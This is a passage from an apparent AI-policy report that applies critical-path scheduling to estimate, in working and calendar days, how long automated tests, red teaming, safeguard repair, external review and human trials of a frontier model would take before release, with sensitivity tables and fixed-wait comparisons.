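Fixed waiting periods are not in the table because a rule sets their length, whatever the tests need.

### How the calculation works

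The method is the one that project planners call the critical path. A step can start as soon as every step it depends on has finished. If step $i$ takes $d_i$ days, the earliest it can finish is

$$F_i = d_i + \max_j F_j,$$

where $j$ runs over the steps it has to wait for. A step that waits for nothing finishes after $d_i$ days. The finish time of the last step, the release decision, is the length of the longest dependent chain. Every other step has some slack, which is the number of days it can slip without delaying the decision.

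The calculation assumes enough people and machines to start every step as soon as it is ready, so it gives a minimum time. A developer that needs its three best biologists for two steps at once will take longer.

### A model that is ready on day 0

Suppose the final checkpoint of a hypothetical model is ready on a Monday morning, day 0. The table counts working days and rounds each step up to whole days, so day 5 is the end of the first working week. Machines run overnight. "Observed" durations come from a case that did the same kind of work, "borrowed" ones come from a different kind of work, and "assumed" ones have no direct source.

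| Step | Starts after | Working days | Finishes on day | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Benchmarks, audit, replays and long runs | Day 0 | 2 | 2 | Borrowed: a 30-hour mathematical proof |
| 2. People check transcripts and correct faults | Step 1 | 3 | 5 | Assumed: 600 hours shared by 25 people |
| 3. First red-team search | Day 0 | 4 | 4 | Assumed, as in the earlier red-teaming example |
| 4. Repair of the safeguards | Step 3 | 5 | 9 | Assumed, as in the same example |
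| 5. Retest, which finds nothing | Step 4 | 4 | 13 | Assumed, as in the same example |
| 6. Outside check of the repaired safeguards | Step 5 | 3 | 16 | Borrowed: AISI's sabotage tests of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 7. External review of the model | Day 0 | 15 | 15 | Observed: METR's three weeks with GPT-5 |
| 8. Chatbot trial | Step 2 | 20 | 25 | Observed: 28 days |
| 9. Laboratory trial | Step 2 | 42 | 47 | Observed: 58 days, including 42 weekdays |
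| 10. First analysis of each trial | Its last session | 5 | 30 and 52 | Assumed |
| 11. Release decision | All steps in the programme | 1 | 6, 17 or 53 | Assumed |

The automated tests, the first attack on the safeguards and the external review all start at the same time. People check the automated results once the runs end. The safeguards are searched for weaknesses, repaired and retested, and an outside evaluator then checks the repaired version. The two human trials start only after the automated results have been checked, on the assumption that participants should not be given a model that might fail a basic test.

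The benchmarks and the audit should fit into the first day, because Kapoor and colleagues ran their benchmarks in hours and Anthropic allowed 24 hours for its audit. One day for OpenAI's replays is an assumption, because Williams and colleagues do not give a running time. The longest run takes the second day. Its length is based on Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One published figure for the proof is about 30 hours, but Anthropic also says that Claude worked on it for 11 days. The two figures may count different parts of the job.

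The 600 hours in step 2 are a guess based on Mythos Preview. Anthropic says the model's full alignment assessment, which was much larger than the 24-hour test, drew on "many hundreds of hours of expert time". Those hours covered more than reading transcripts, but an evaluator also has to check benchmarks and replays.

The schedule assumes that the safeguards exist on day 0 and that repairing them means retraining a separate classifier, which leaves the model and the other results unchanged.

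For the human trials, the schedule assumes that all design, approval, recruitment and training happen before day 0. This is generous, since the laboratory trial took more than a year in all. Even after careful preparation, Hong and colleagues had to relax an entry requirement on the second day because so few participants met it. Allowing five days for a first analysis assumes that the team has already written its code and that the developer acts on the main result without waiting for a paper.

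### Three programmes

| Programme | Longest dependent chain | Working days | Calendar days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests only | 2 + 3 + 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Those plus red teaming and external review | 4 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 1 | 17 | 23 |
| Those plus both human trials | 2 + 3 + 42 + 5 + 1 | 53 | 73 |

In the automated programme, human checks take half the time. The six days fit the AI Security Institute's 2024 estimate of one to two weeks for its lightest tests, including the write-up.

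The time needed to repair and retest the safeguards determines how long the second programme takes. The external review finishes only one day earlier. If each had an 80% chance of finishing on time, and their delays were unrelated, there would be a 64% chance that both finished on time. A developer that announced a launch for day 18 would therefore probably be taking more risk than either chance of delay suggests on its own.

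The laboratory trial determines the third total, and its sessions take up 42 of the 53 days. The chatbot trial has 22 days of slack, so leaving it out would save no time. Leaving out the laboratory trial would reduce the total to 31 days, which the chatbot trial would then determine.

If every step had to wait for the one before it, the third programme would take 109 working days. Running steps at the same time already cuts that by more than half.

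### Changing one assumption at a time

The table shows the total in working days after each change. The second and third checkpoint rows each build on the row above, while every other row starts from the original schedule.

| Change | Automated only | With red teaming and external review | With human trials too |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 17 | 53 |
| Ten times as many machines | 6 | 17 | 53 |
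| Twice as many transcript readers and red teamers | 5 | 16 | 52 |
| First search and repair on an earlier checkpoint | 6 | 16 | 53 |
| External review on an earlier checkpoint as well | 6 | 8 | 53 |
| Both human trials on an earlier checkpoint as well | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| One failed retest | 6 | 26 | 53 |
| A repair that changes the model's weights | 6 | 25 | 62 |
| US and UK government tests in sequence, about a week each | 6 | 17 | 53 |
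| The same, but the US test takes 30 days | 6 | 29 | 53 |

**Computing power.** Having ten times as many machines would not change any of the totals, because the schedule already assumes enough machines. It would help an evaluator who had too few. If 21,730 benchmark attempts take ten minutes each, 20 machines would need about 181 hours. They would finish on the second Monday, and the automated programme would take ten working days. With 200 machines, the attempts would take about 18 hours, and the total would return to six days.

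Faster chips could save the first and third programmes a day each. If they cut the 30-hour run to 21 hours, as in one of the earlier examples, the run ends before the second morning. The second programme would take just as long, since the automated tests don't delay it.

A single very long run would have the opposite effect. If it took 11 days, the automated programme would take 13 working days and the second programme would stay at 17. The third would take 60 if the human trials still waited for the result.

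**Testers.** Twice as many readers could check the transcripts in a day and a half, which rounds up to two days. Twice as many red teamers would not halve the search time if each first needs, say, 10 hours of learning. In a four-day search, each person works 32 hours, of which 22 are productive. With twice as many people, each needs 10 hours of learning and 11 productive hours, so the search takes 21 hours, or three days after rounding up.

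The two searches together take two days less, but the second programme saves only one day because its total now depends on the external review. Doubling the outside teams as well would cut the total to 14 days if their work divided perfectly, though Apollo Research's experience with Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that it often would not.

More participants would not shorten either human trial. Eight-hour days might cut the laboratory sessions to 20 working days, though that is optimistic. The laboratory trial would then end on the same day as the chatbot trial, and the third programme would take 31 days. Shortening the laboratory trial further would not shorten the programme unless the chatbot trial became shorter too.

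**An earlier checkpoint.** If red teamers do the first search and the developer makes the repair before day 0, only a four-day test of the final configuration remains. This shortens the safeguards chain by nine days but the total by only one, again because of the external review. The total falls further if outside evaluators also do their main work early and only repeat their quick tests on the final model. The second programme then takes eight days, with four for the test, three for the outside check and one for the decision.

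Moving the human trials to an earlier checkpoint brings the third programme down to eight days too. That checkpoint would have to come from about nine weeks before the final one, because the automated tests, the laboratory sessions and the first analysis take 52 working days and only seven of those can fall after day 0. The trial results would then come from a model with nine weeks less training, so the developer would have to use automated tests on both versions to show that the difference doesn't matter.

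Each failed retest adds nine working days to the safeguards chain, five for the repair and four for another retest. One failure delays the second programme from day 17 to day 26, and two delay it to day 35. In the third programme, the safeguards chain has 36 days of slack while the laboratory trial runs, so only a fifth failure would delay the decision.

That holds only if the repairs don't change the model's weights. If the first repair changes them on day 9, the automated tests, the external review and the human trials all have to start again. This is the only change in the table that lengthens the third programme.

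**Government tests.** CAISI had a week (five working days) to test Claude Opus 4.5, and AISI had eight days (six working days). Run one after the other, these tests end on day 11, well before the external review, so the order makes no difference. If the US government used the full 30 days that its voluntary scheme allows, its test alone would last until day 22. The second programme would then take 23 days if AISI tested at the same time, and 29 if AISI had to wait for the US test to finish.

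According to miclchen, METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. An external review that short would leave the second programme at 17 days, because the safeguards would not be ready any sooner. A longer review would extend the programme, to 21 days if it took the European code's 20 business days.

### Adding a fixed wait

The table gives the earliest release, in calendar days, if a rule also set a minimum wait. The wait lengths come from the proposals in the previous section.

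| Fixed wait | Automated only (8 calendar days) | With red teaming and external review (23) | With human trials too (73) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 14 | 23 | 73 |
| 60 days | 60 | 60 | 73 |
| 90 days | 90 | 90 | 90 |

A 14-day wait would leave spare time only in the automated programme. A 60-day wait would end 13 days before the decision in the third programme, which is the longest. A 90-day wait would cover all three programmes and leave 17 days to spare in the third. Those 17 days include 12 or 13 working days, enough for one failed retest but not for two if the failures came at the end.
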